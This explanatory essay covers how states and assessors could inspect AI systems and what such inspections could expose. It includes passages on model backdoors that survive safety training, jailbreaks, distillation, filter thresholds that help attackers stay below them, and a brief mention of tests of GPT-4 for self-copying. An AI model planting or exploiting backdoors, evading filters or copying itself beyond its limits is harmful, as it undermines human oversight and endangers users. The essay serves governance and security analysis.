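# AI inspections and the protection of the systems inspected

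## What AI inspections check and what they can expose

In an AI inspection, outsiders check whether the organisation that builds or runs an AI system keeps a rule or a promise. The rule or promise may come from a treaty, a national law or a company's own published policy. Inspectors may count machines in a data centre, read records, question staff or test the system directly. Any of these methods can reveal a military use, a trade secret or a file that lets anyone who copies it run the system, all of which the owner has good reason to guard. Governments and independent assessors already test AI companies' products, but inspections between rival states exist only as proposals.

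### Making and running a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check one another's AI commitments, divides the production of such a model into data, algorithms and compute. Data means the text, images and other material the model learns from. Algorithms are the code that turns this material into a model. Compute is the hardware that does the calculating. For a frontier model, this means thousands of specialised chips in one data centre, a building that supplies them with power, cooling and fast network links.

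During training, the code passes the data through an enormous set of numbers, measures how far the output is from what it should have been, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for weeks or months. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without having paid to train it. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to shape its behaviour. Using the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference.

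Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest runs in 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Such a run used tens of thousands of chips and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the largest runs have grown since.

An inspector could ask to see a developer's data, code, weights, or chips, or the records that machines and staff leave behind. Chips are the easiest to check because they are physical objects in finite supply, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them. Data and code are much harder, since a developer can copy either in moments and has no good way to show that no other copy exists. Most plans for international inspection therefore start from hardware, including the eight compared in *How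 to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. Most chips that can run a model can also train one, as MIRI's *Summary* of its longer work on verification points out (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a non-profit that wants governments to halt frontier development). A hall of servers looks much the same from the aisle whether it is training a new model or answering customers. Harack and colleagues note that someone with substantial data on how the hardware behaves will still struggle to tell one kind of workload, or job run on the chips, from another, even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

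### Who inspects whom

The inspector is the person or body that checks compliance, and the inspected party is the state or company whose compliance is in question. Technical papers call them the Verifier and the Prover. "Prover" is apt because an honest inspected party usually wants to prove its honesty on terms it can accept. The inspection regime is the set of rules that determine what inspectors may see, when, and with what tools, and who receives their findings.

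These roles appear in three different settings. In one, rival states send officials to inspect each other's data centres, where they count the chips, look for tampering and perhaps leave cameras behind. MIRI compares this to the visits that American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors made under the START nuclear treaties.

In other cases, governments test models made by companies, often companies from their own country. For example, before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes tested its abilities in biology and hacking, among other things.

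Independent assessors do similar work, either for the public or under contract to the company. In 2023 a team from the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before release to see whether it could copy itself to other machines and gather resources. That team later became a separate organisation, METR. As of December 2026, some assessors work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. This is called embedded assessment.

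MIRI argues that some tools designed for treaties would be overkill for domestic use, because companies tend to be less adversarial than rival states and less willing to break the law. That seems right about how much cheating an inspector should expect, but it is less reassuring about leaks, since a company can trust its government's testers completely and still worry that someone might break into the testers' computers.

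Government testing and independent assessment both exist in December 2026, but no international agreement in force appears to give inspectors access to AI systems, so far as public records show. The closest thing to a negotiation is between the United States and China. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, as Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

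In November, Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a promise would be very hard to inspect, and neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

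Published accounts of these deals mention a hotline, talks and a principle, but no inspectors. The rules that inspectors would enforce are mostly missing too. In late November, Gilad Abiri suggested in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. In the same week, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on how the two states might check each other's commitments. They judge that the available methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing.

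MIRI thinks states could begin counting chips in person almost immediately if they reached an agreement. However, Harack and colleagues judge that rules about what data-centre chips compute can't be verified today, but could be after about five years of serious effort.

### Two states and a size limit

Suppose two states, A and B, agree to declare to each other every training run above a size limit, set here at 10²⁵ FLOP for the sake of arithmetic. The agreement bans nothing, but each state must convince the other that it has declared every such run.

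A's declaration might list each run's location, dates, number of chips and total compute. B's inspectors then have to check that the entries are true (declared activity) and look for runs and sites that A has kept off the list (undeclared activity). These tasks require different methods and fail in different ways.

Wasil and colleagues describe visits to declared data centres in which inspectors match the identifying number on each chip to an inventory, look for signs of tampering, and read logs of what the chips have been doing. The agreement would have to require these logs, because existing chips may not have them. The inspected party could also falsify the logs. MIRI describes one safeguard, which is to re-run a fraction of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust. If a log entry is false, the repeated job should not give the recorded result.

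A cleverer cheat would leave the logs accurate and disguise the run. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training over many sites and many small jobs with little loss of efficiency, and they suggest that inspectors check a random sample of small jobs. Suppose A cuts an undeclared run into a thousand jobs, each too small to need declaring, and B examines one small job in every hundred. The chance that B picks at least one of the thousand is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. But B also has to recognise that the job is part of a larger run. If inspectors who get only a brief look recognise such a job one time in twenty, the chance of catching the run drops to about 39%. A longer look would raise that chance, but it would also show B more of A's code and data, most of it from jobs unrelated to the violation.

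Ruling out undeclared activity is harder still, because A can show that it has a data centre by letting inspectors in, but has no comparable way to show that it has no others. Harack and colleagues describe a partial remedy. If B knows roughly how many chips A owns, every chip that A accounts for reduces the number that could be in secret use. The method depends on the accuracy of B's estimate of the total, which secret production or smuggling would reduce.

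That estimate is still rough. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry and estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them, about 78%, to the companies that own them, but has identified the facilities for only 15%. It looked for large sites and relied on public sources, so a government with its own satellites and informants should do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

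A would need far fewer. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak speed, 10,000 of them reach the 10²⁵ limit in 29 days. So A could break the agreement in a month with one building at the threshold of reliable satellite detection, holding one in every 2,000 of the world's frontier chips. Two buildings, each half that size, could do it in the same time if A can link them efficiently.

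A higher limit would make B's search easier and leave more training undeclared. New chips are also less of a problem than old ones, because so few firms can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms supply the high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could in principle follow each new chip from the factory to its declared location.

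Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, enforcement would fail first against hidden capacity, while monitoring of known sites would hold up. Their reasoning on hidden capacity is persuasive. Their confidence about known sites depends on a regime that gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips from the start, and they set aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections a state would raise to it. Those objections may decide whether A signs.

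The table sets B's questions beside the evidence that could answer them and the secrets that the same evidence might give away.

| What B needs to know | Evidence that would help | What A may want to keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips A has, and where | Inventories, serial numbers, site visits | Sites of military and intelligence computing; shortages of chips |
| Whether a declared run was as large as A says | Activity logs, power and network readings, training records | How efficiently A's developers train, and by what methods |
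| Whether other jobs were really inference or small experiments | Samples of the work, re-run on trusted machines | Code, weights, training data, users' queries |
| Whether A has left anything off the list | Satellite images, customs and energy records, interviews with staff | Who the key researchers are; sites that have no bearing on the agreement |

B is entitled to learn only whether A's list is true and complete. Anything else its inspectors learn is collateral information. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest limiting access so that inspectors can establish that no unauthorised run is under way but can't see what the chips are working on.

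Some of A's secrets would be harder to protect than others. Weights are large files, and an inspector would need a device or a network connection to remove them. Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better, are often short enough to remember. A complete inventory of AI chips with addresses would also serve as a list of targets, and Harack and colleagues expect armed forces that depend on AI chips to refuse to reveal where all their chips are. B has armed forces and AI companies too, and A's inspectors will expect the same access to B's sites that B demands at A's.

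## The trade-off between transparency and security

State A wants to prove to state B that it has declared every large training run, without revealing anything else. The conflict between these two aims is the transparency-security trade-off, and writers on AI agreements mostly take the idea from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Coe and Vaynman, both political scientists, note that the world spent about 2.7 trillion dollars on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals could keep the same balance of power for less money by cutting their forces in step, but they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting the other side inspect it, so they ask why states so often refuse.

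They argue that a deal can work only if inspectors see enough that a cheater would expect to get caught. But if they see too much, the inspectors' own government might do better to use the knowledge in a war or an arms race than to keep the deal.

### The two conditions

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states repeatedly divide a set of disputed issues. One can invest in new weapons, and the other can respond with war, sanctions or a build-up of its own. The state that might arm decides whether to admit inspectors. In the formulas, A is the inspecting state and B the inspected one, the reverse of their roles in the training-run example.

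The first condition keeps the inspected state honest:

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau_o(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k+\delta\lambda\,[W_n^B-V_p^B]$$

The right-hand side is the inspected state's incentive to cheat. An attempt to arm costs $k$ and succeeds in any one period with probability $\lambda$. If it succeeds, the state can expect $W_n^B$ from a conflict, compared with $V_p^B$ if it is caught and punished. The discount factor $\delta$, which is below 1, reduces the value of gains that arrive a period later.

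The left-hand side is the expected penalty. $S$ is the surplus that the deal creates over what the two states would have if it collapsed into punishment. It is therefore the most that the inspecting state can offer as a reward and later withdraw. A state that cheats loses this reward if the new weapons appear, which happens with probability $\lambda$, or if the attempt fails but inspectors notice it. The chance that they notice is $\tau_o$, the model's measure of transparency.

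The second condition keeps the deal safe:

$$1+\delta W_o^A-k+\delta\,[\lambda W_n^B+(1-\lambda)V_c^B] \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

The fraction on the right is the value of everything the two states can divide, now and later. The 1 on the left is the current period, which passes before either state can break the deal. $W_o^A$ is the inspecting state's expected value from a conflict in which it used what its inspectors had learned. The remaining terms are what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, with $V_c^B$ as its value if that attempt fails. If these outside options add up to more than the total to be divided, no division will keep both states in the deal.

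More transparency makes the first condition easier to meet, because cheats get caught more often. It also raises $W_o^A$, because inspectors who see more learn more about where to strike and whom to recruit, and this makes the second condition harder to meet. Coe and Vaynman write $\underline{\tau}$ for the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating and $\overline{\tau_o}$ for the highest level that is safe. A deal with inspectors is possible only if

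$$\underline{\tau}\le\overline{\tau_o}$$

When $W_o^A$ rises steeply, the maximum safe level of monitoring falls below the minimum needed for deterrence. The states can then agree only if their own spies and satellites provide that minimum without inspectors.

In the model, if inspections exposed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and would never require perfect monitoring. This result depends on the assumption that enough access makes detection certain. That was plausible for missile factories but is less obviously true of computing, where an inspector who has the logs may still fail to recognise a forbidden job.

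In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can each arm and inspect the other, as A and B would. If the trade-off is too severe for either of them, there is no deal.

### A simplified example

This example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than the model. It treats exposure as a plain loss to the inspected state and leaves out bargaining and time.

Suppose that the inspected state gains 2 by cheating and loses 10 if caught. If inspectors detect cheating with probability $p$, deterring it requires $10p$ to be at least 2, so $p$ must be at least 0.2. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 1 to the state, and that it loses $40p^2$ from exposure. This loss rises with the square of $p$ because each increase in certainty requires a more intrusive search than the last. The state will sign only if $40p^2$ is no more than 1, which limits $p$ to about 0.16.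 No agreement is possible, because inspections good enough to deter cheating would expose the state to a loss of at least 1.6, more than the agreement is worth to it.

Suppose a better design, perhaps a device that shows inspectors less of what surrounds the item they are checking, reduces the loss from exposure to $8p^2$. The probability of detection can then rise to 0.35, and a deal is possible at any value from 0.2 to 0.35. At 0.2, the state loses 0.32 of the benefit to exposure and keeps 0.68.

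The design was better than it needed to be, since cutting the 40 to 25 would have been just enough. Raising the penalty for getting caught to 13 would also work, because a detection probability of about 0.154 would then deter cheating, slightly below the original limit of 0.158.

### What the historical cases found

Coe and Vaynman compare their theory with three periods of rivalry. One is the dispute over Iraq's weapons after 1991. They argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors because he feared for his regime's safety.

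The period between the world wars offers another example of this trade-off. The great powers agreed at Washington and London to limit large warships without using inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns. Aircraft were different, because a factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers. Close Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had shown that inspectors could police land and air forces, and France wanted similar inspections in any new agreement. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how few supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

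During the Cold War, in 1964, the United States proposed to freeze the number of missiles and bombers, but the plan needed inspections that the Soviet Union rejected and that American officials privately disliked too. The later SALT I agreement relied on satellites for verification. The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could see them but couldn't reliably count missiles.

The other pair concerns medium-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but stopped once officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories. The two sides reached the INF Treaty of 1987 after they narrowed the access and American engineers devised a sensor that could detect a banned missile leaving a Soviet plant while revealing little about the permitted ones. This is the closest historical parallel to the better design in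 the example.

The cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and some of the outcomes also had other causes. They acknowledge in their appendix, for instance, that the freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. They also calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure doesn't show how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

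### Where AI computing fits

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two variables to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and it determines how much inspectors need to see. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines what else inspectors will see during an inspection.

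| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Agreements that rely on spying or tightly limited visits: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Intrusive inspection of a narrow activity: production of nuclear fuel | Almost no agreements: cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 |

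Vaynman and Volpe apply this scheme to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They place five in the bottom right-hand corner, which they call the "dead zone". Of these five, only biotechnology has an arms control treaty, and that treaty has no inspectors.

A technology can move from one category to another. In the early 1960s, American analysts struggled to tell Soviet missiles from space rockets because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By the 1970s, the missiles sat in silos and the space rockets had grown larger. Vaynman and Volpe credit this change for the success of SALT I, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both probably helped, but the remedies differ: states can improve their sensors or change how they build and house whatever they are limiting.

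Arms control for satellites became harder over time. The first satellites did a few specialised jobs, but by the 1980s both armies and shipping companies depended on them. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 and failed each time.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. They argue that military AI will look like civilian AI, with any difference hidden in the code, and that armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of possession, although a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

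Their forecast is about AI systems in general, but large-scale training has a more visible footprint. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, places it somewhere between missiles in silos and biotechnology. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he describes a training cluster as a physical industrial installation, but says the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

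AI computing is only partly distinguishable. A large data centre is easy to recognise, but the job running inside it is not. The agreement between A and B makes the problem slightly easier because it covers every run above the limit, whatever its purpose. B still has to tell a large training run from other work, which is difficult, but it doesn't have to determine whether the run is military or what the model is for.

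AI does about as badly as it could on integration, because the same hall can serve a chatbot, a bank and an air force, and an inspector there may learn something about all three. Housing military and civilian systems in separate buildings would help, and Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as good practice. But military chips can also train large models, so exempting military halls from the agreement would give A somewhere to hide a training run, while including them would send inspectors where the most sensitive work is done.

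The historical record is only indirect evidence about chips. Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and left out components such as microprocessors. They think most of the technologies they left out would belong in the dead zone, and they know of no agreements that limit those technologies. But they add that states had little to gain from limiting them, which may not be true of AI chips.

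### Three factors in the case of A and B

According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of the trade-off for a particular inspection method depends on how sensitive the information is, how specific the disclosure is, and what the other side can find out on its own.

Some of the things B might ask for are much more sensitive than others. Harack and colleagues think that businesses may tolerate inspectors knowing where their chips are, even if armed forces won't. Model weights and training methods are more sensitive than chip locations, since a rival could use them directly. Harack and colleagues also mention that inspection could expose a bluff. If A has fewer working chips than B believes, an accurate count would damage A, just as an inspection of its stores would have damaged Britain.

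Specificity is how closely the information inspectors receive matches the question they are supposed to answer. Harack and colleagues point out that a method which showed compliance and revealed nothing else might involve no trade-off. Past methods have rarely come close to this. The fear that inspectors would collect trade secrets is one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol.

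Even A's own declaration could reveal too much. Suppose A declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips over 29 days. B can divide the total by the number of chips and the number of seconds, and find that chips like the H100 ran at about 40% of their peak speed. A may regard this figure as a trade secret, because it shows how efficiently its engineers use their chips. If A declared only that the run had passed the limit, B couldn't calculate the figure, but it would also have fewer numbers to check against the logs and power readings.

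A neutral body could receive the full figures and tell B only whether A had complied. Coe and Vaynman say that this would in principle remove the trade-off. But both states would have to trust the body to report violations honestly and to keep B's spies out.

What B's spies already know reduces both how much inspectors have to find out and how much they can give away. The invented numbers illustrate the first effect. If spies alone detect cheating one time in ten, and inspectors work independently of them, the inspectors need a detection rate of only 0.11 to raise the combined chance of detection to 0.2. With the original design, the harm of exposure then falls from 1.6 to 0.49, and a deal becomes possible without new technology.

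For A and B, though, spying helps most with locating data centres, which is the easier half of the problem. B can already photograph A's largest data centres, so a visit reveals little about where they are. To learn what the chips are doing, B would need sources inside A's companies, unless AI secrets leak anyway, as some advocates of broad inspection argue.

The two states may also differ in how much they have left to hide. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a country's security less if it has a free press and civilian firms own the sites than if the government conceals its affairs and the army runs the facilities. If B is more closed than A, it may refuse access that A is willing to grant. During the Cold War, the United States usually asked for inspections and the Soviet Union usually refused them.

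Harack and colleagues nevertheless think that workable trade-offs are likely for most of the agreements they examine, which is hard to reconcile with Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism. They differ mainly because Vaynman and Volpe assume that inspectors would need access to the inner workings of AI systems, while Harack and colleagues expect special hardware to confirm that a computation followed the rules while keeping its contents private. Their optimism depends on a forecast about engineering, and A's military would want to see the hardware working before relying on it.

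### Other reasons to refuse

Rivals might reject an agreement even if inspections were perfectly safe. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), David Trachtenberg, a former senior official at the US defence department, argues that the United States wants to preserve the present world order while Russia and China want to replace it. He concludes that no agreement can bridge such a difference, and cites a long record of Soviet and Russian cheating.

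Coe and Vaynman's model already assumes that the two states want opposite things. In the model, they can reach a deal without goodwill as long as each prefers to spend less for the same balance of power, and even a state that hopes to overturn the world order can want to save money. This seems a good answer to the argument that opposed goals rule out a deal.

It doesn't address another of Trachtenberg's examples, in which the Soviet Union greatly expanded its offensive missiles after signing the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. A state can respect a limit and put its effort into whatever the limit doesn't cover. For AI, Daley notes that better algorithms could produce a dangerous model from a training run below the threshold, and that existing models can gain abilities by doing more computation when they answer, without a new training run.

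Domestic politics may also decide how this trade-off is settled. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley observes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors.

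Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks and doves disagree over verification because giving inspectors access is dangerous. If access were safe, governments could grant whatever the most suspicious faction demanded. That would satisfy a faction that sincerely wanted proof, but one that wanted no agreement could keep raising its demands. Daley worries that such demands and the fear of spying would reinforce each other.

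The state that leads the AI race may not want restraint. A large enough lead might bring a lasting and decisive advantage, and a leader that expected this would hurt itself by warning its rival. Daley says that verification can't create a common interest where there is none. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also allows that cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States can keep its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights.

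Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers a partial reply in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower. In the main example, each state values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4, and expects to end up with half the control. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause and 40% if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A pause is then worth 2.5 to each state and a race 1.0. The leader gains from pausing too, because a catastrophe would destroy what it had won.

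These payoffs are assumptions, and the result depends on the equal shares. If the leader instead expects nine-tenths of the control if it races and half if it pauses, Gan's formula makes racing worth 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 × 4) − 0.8, or 1.96. Pausing is still better by 0.54, but enough monitoring to deter cheating lowers each state's payoff by 0.86 at the start of Gan's original example, so this leader would refuse. If the chance of catastrophe were 10% either way, racing would be worth 3.34, and the leader would refuse even if monitoring didn't lower its payoff. The reply works only for a leader that thinks the race is dangerous and doesn't expect to lose much of its lead by pausing.

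The agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time. Both states keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause but under 6 after two years. Inspectors must therefore detect cheating sooner, which costs more, and in the main example the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the harm from exposing secrets. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out the agreement from the first day, so exposure would do the same if its harm equaled that cost.

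The agreement between A and B restricts a leader less than a pause would, since the leader may train models of any size and gives up only the chance to surprise its rival. Daley thinks both sides might accept it if neither expects a short lead to last and each fears the expense of an emergency effort to catch up. But a leader whose advantage depends on keeping its model weights secure has the most to lose from letting inspectors near them.

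## What an inspector could take away

Model weights are the obvious target for a spy on an inspection team, but some other targets are harder to protect. Inspectors, or people who gain their access, could obtain any of the six things in this table.

| What is at risk | Who would gain most | Can the owner undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous model | Hackers and others who have no comparable model | The owner can close the account, but can't reverse what the user did with it |
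| Model weights | Rival states and companies; criminals with enough chips | No |
| Algorithmic secrets | Rivals that already have chips and engineers | No, though secrets lose value as others discover them |
| Hazardous test results | Attackers, including would-be makers of weapons | Partly: a developer can repair a safeguard but can't withdraw instructions |
| Knowledge of security weaknesses | Anyone planning a break-in | Usually, if the owner learns of the leak before someone uses it |
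| Power to alter a model | Saboteurs, above all hostile states | Yes, if someone notices and a clean copy exists |

When someone sends questions to a model, it runs on the developer's machines, where the developer can watch the traffic and cut it off. Someone who steals the weights escapes both controls and can fine-tune the model to remove its safety training. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fill the memory of 25 chips like Nvidia's H100, so a well-funded criminal group could run one.

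A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they have leaked. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite the case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. They also describe a slower kind of theft called distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. An inspector who is only allowed to ask the model questions could therefore still take part of its value, though the developer would probably notice so many questions.

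According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by the American research institute RAND, algorithmic secrets are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and some can be learned from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The report counts 44 ways of stealing them. A better training method is little use to someone who can't train a large model, so the main beneficiaries of a theft would be other frontier developers and the states behind them.

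Tests for dangerous abilities create new secrets. A test transcript may contain usable facts about a pathogen, or a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards. Similarly, an inspector who checks whether a company protects its weights properly has to learn how the protection works and where it is weak.

Someone with permission to change a model could also plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a chosen trigger. Hurel and colleagues note that a backdoor affects every later user, whereas a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training, lasts for one session. In one experiment they cite, backdoors survived further safety training. For rival states, the mere possibility of a backdoor would be a problem. If B's inspectors had been able to change a model that A's armed forces use, A might have to discard the model without ever finding a backdoor.

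### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each is 2 terabytes. An ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second could send that out of the building in about four and a half hours. If the operator limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte a second, copying the model takes 23 days, and at 10 kilobytes a second, more than six years. A page of notes on a training method is about 3,000 characters, which takes only 0.3 seconds to send even at 10 kilobytes a second.

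A thief can shrink the file by storing each weight in half a byte. This makes the model somewhat worse but cuts the copying time to under 6 days at 1 megabyte a second, or 19 months at 10 kilobytes a second. A 2-terabyte drive also fits in a pocket, so limiting network speed does little to prevent theft unless the operator controls what people carry in and out.

The amount an inspector could take also depends on the length of the visit. Over four weeks, an inspector with sole use of a 10-kilobyte-per-second connection could remove 24 gigabytes, or 1.2% of the original file. That would be useless as a copy of the model, but 24 gigabytes can hold about four billion words of text, which would be plenty of answers for distillation.

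Such a tight limit suits a test room better than a public service. If a model writes 400 characters a second for each user, 25 users would fill the connection. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it limits the rate at which data can leave its systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 essay on AI companies' defences, notes that Anthropic enforces this limit through the network, whereas a stricter standard would build it into the hardware.

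### How secrets could get out

The simplest way for information to leak through an inspection is for an inspector to be a spy. Searches and escorts can stop a spy from removing a drive, but not from remembering a conversation or noticing which engineers seem unhappy. A government that chooses its own inspectors can send people who know what to look for.

Even an honest inspector can leak information if someone breaks into the inspector's computer or threatens the inspector's family. Hurel and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which hackers stole the digital keys of Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce, and used them to copy large amounts of data. Because the companies had all trusted the same supplier, the hackers didn't need to break into each one separately. An assessor that holds keys to several AI developers would be a similar target.

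Inspectors also change jobs, and some work for several companies at once. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that assessors could carry know-how from one developer to another without meaning to. This is hard to police because the most useful thing an inspector learns may be that an approach failed, which no search would find. A former inspector may save a new employer months of work by advising against that approach.

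Finally, an account left open after an inspection gives a hacker more time to take data out, which makes limits on outgoing data less effective. According to Hurel and colleagues, access to a company's computing infrastructure is the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

A leak at Anthropic in April 2026 shows how access for outside workers can go wrong, although it involved a contractor rather than an inspection. On 7 April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed source, who also gave a live demonstration.

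One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models, and worked out where to find Mythos Preview online. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems.

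As far as anyone has reported, the group could only use the model and never had its weights, so Anthropic could cut off its access. But the group had reportedly stayed away from hacking tasks to avoid attention, and it still had access when the story appeared. A more malicious user could have done a lot of damage in two weeks.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed David Lindner, a security executive, for the Fortune article *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. Lindner called the leak almost inevitable. About 40 companies had permission to use the model, which he thought probably meant thousands of people. Suppose each of 2,000 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking access in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 86%, and adding ten equally reliable inspectors would raise it by little more than 0.1 percentage points. If a rival state picks the ten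 inspectors, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being a spy, there is a 65% chance that at least one is. The figures in this example are invented, but they suggest that who chooses the inspectors matters much more than adding a few trusted ones.

### What each level of access allows

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for assessors who test a model for dangerous abilities. The inspectors in the example of A and B may not need any of them, since they want to know how large a training run was, not what the model can do. Inspectors checking compliance with an agreement that banned particular abilities would need at least the lowest level.

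At Access Level 1 (AL1), assessors can question the model before its release and read the reasoning it writes before answering. They can also use versions without safety training and switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. This is enough to find obvious dangers but not to show that a model is safe, because assessors can try only a tiny share of all possible questions, and such tests are unreliable at finding backdoors.

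AL1, which specialists call "black-box" access, exposes little about how the company built the model. However, it lets assessors use a version that will answer almost anything. If a hacker took over an assessor's account, that version would be more useful to the hacker than the public one.

AL2 also lets assessors fine-tune the model and see the probability it gives to each possible next word. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. The probabilities let assessors estimate how often the model would give a harmful answer without asking the same question thousands of times. But the probabilities can also reveal the model's size and parts of its design, as researchers showed in 2024. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers doesn't prevent this, because the replies themselves contain this information.

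At AL3, assessors can examine the model's activations, which are the numbers passing through the network as it produces an answer, and its gradients, which show how small changes to the weights would affect the result. They also get details of the training data, full reports of the company's own tests, and the thresholds at which the filters act. This level of access allows the most accurate assessment but also exposes the most information. Someone with enough of it might reconstruct parts of the model, and the thresholds would help an attacker stay just below them.

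Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels, but their AL3 includes full access to the weights. Charnock and colleagues don't list the weights among what assessors receive, and suggest that assessors work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. An agreement that promised "AL3" without defining it could therefore lead to two very different levels of exposure.

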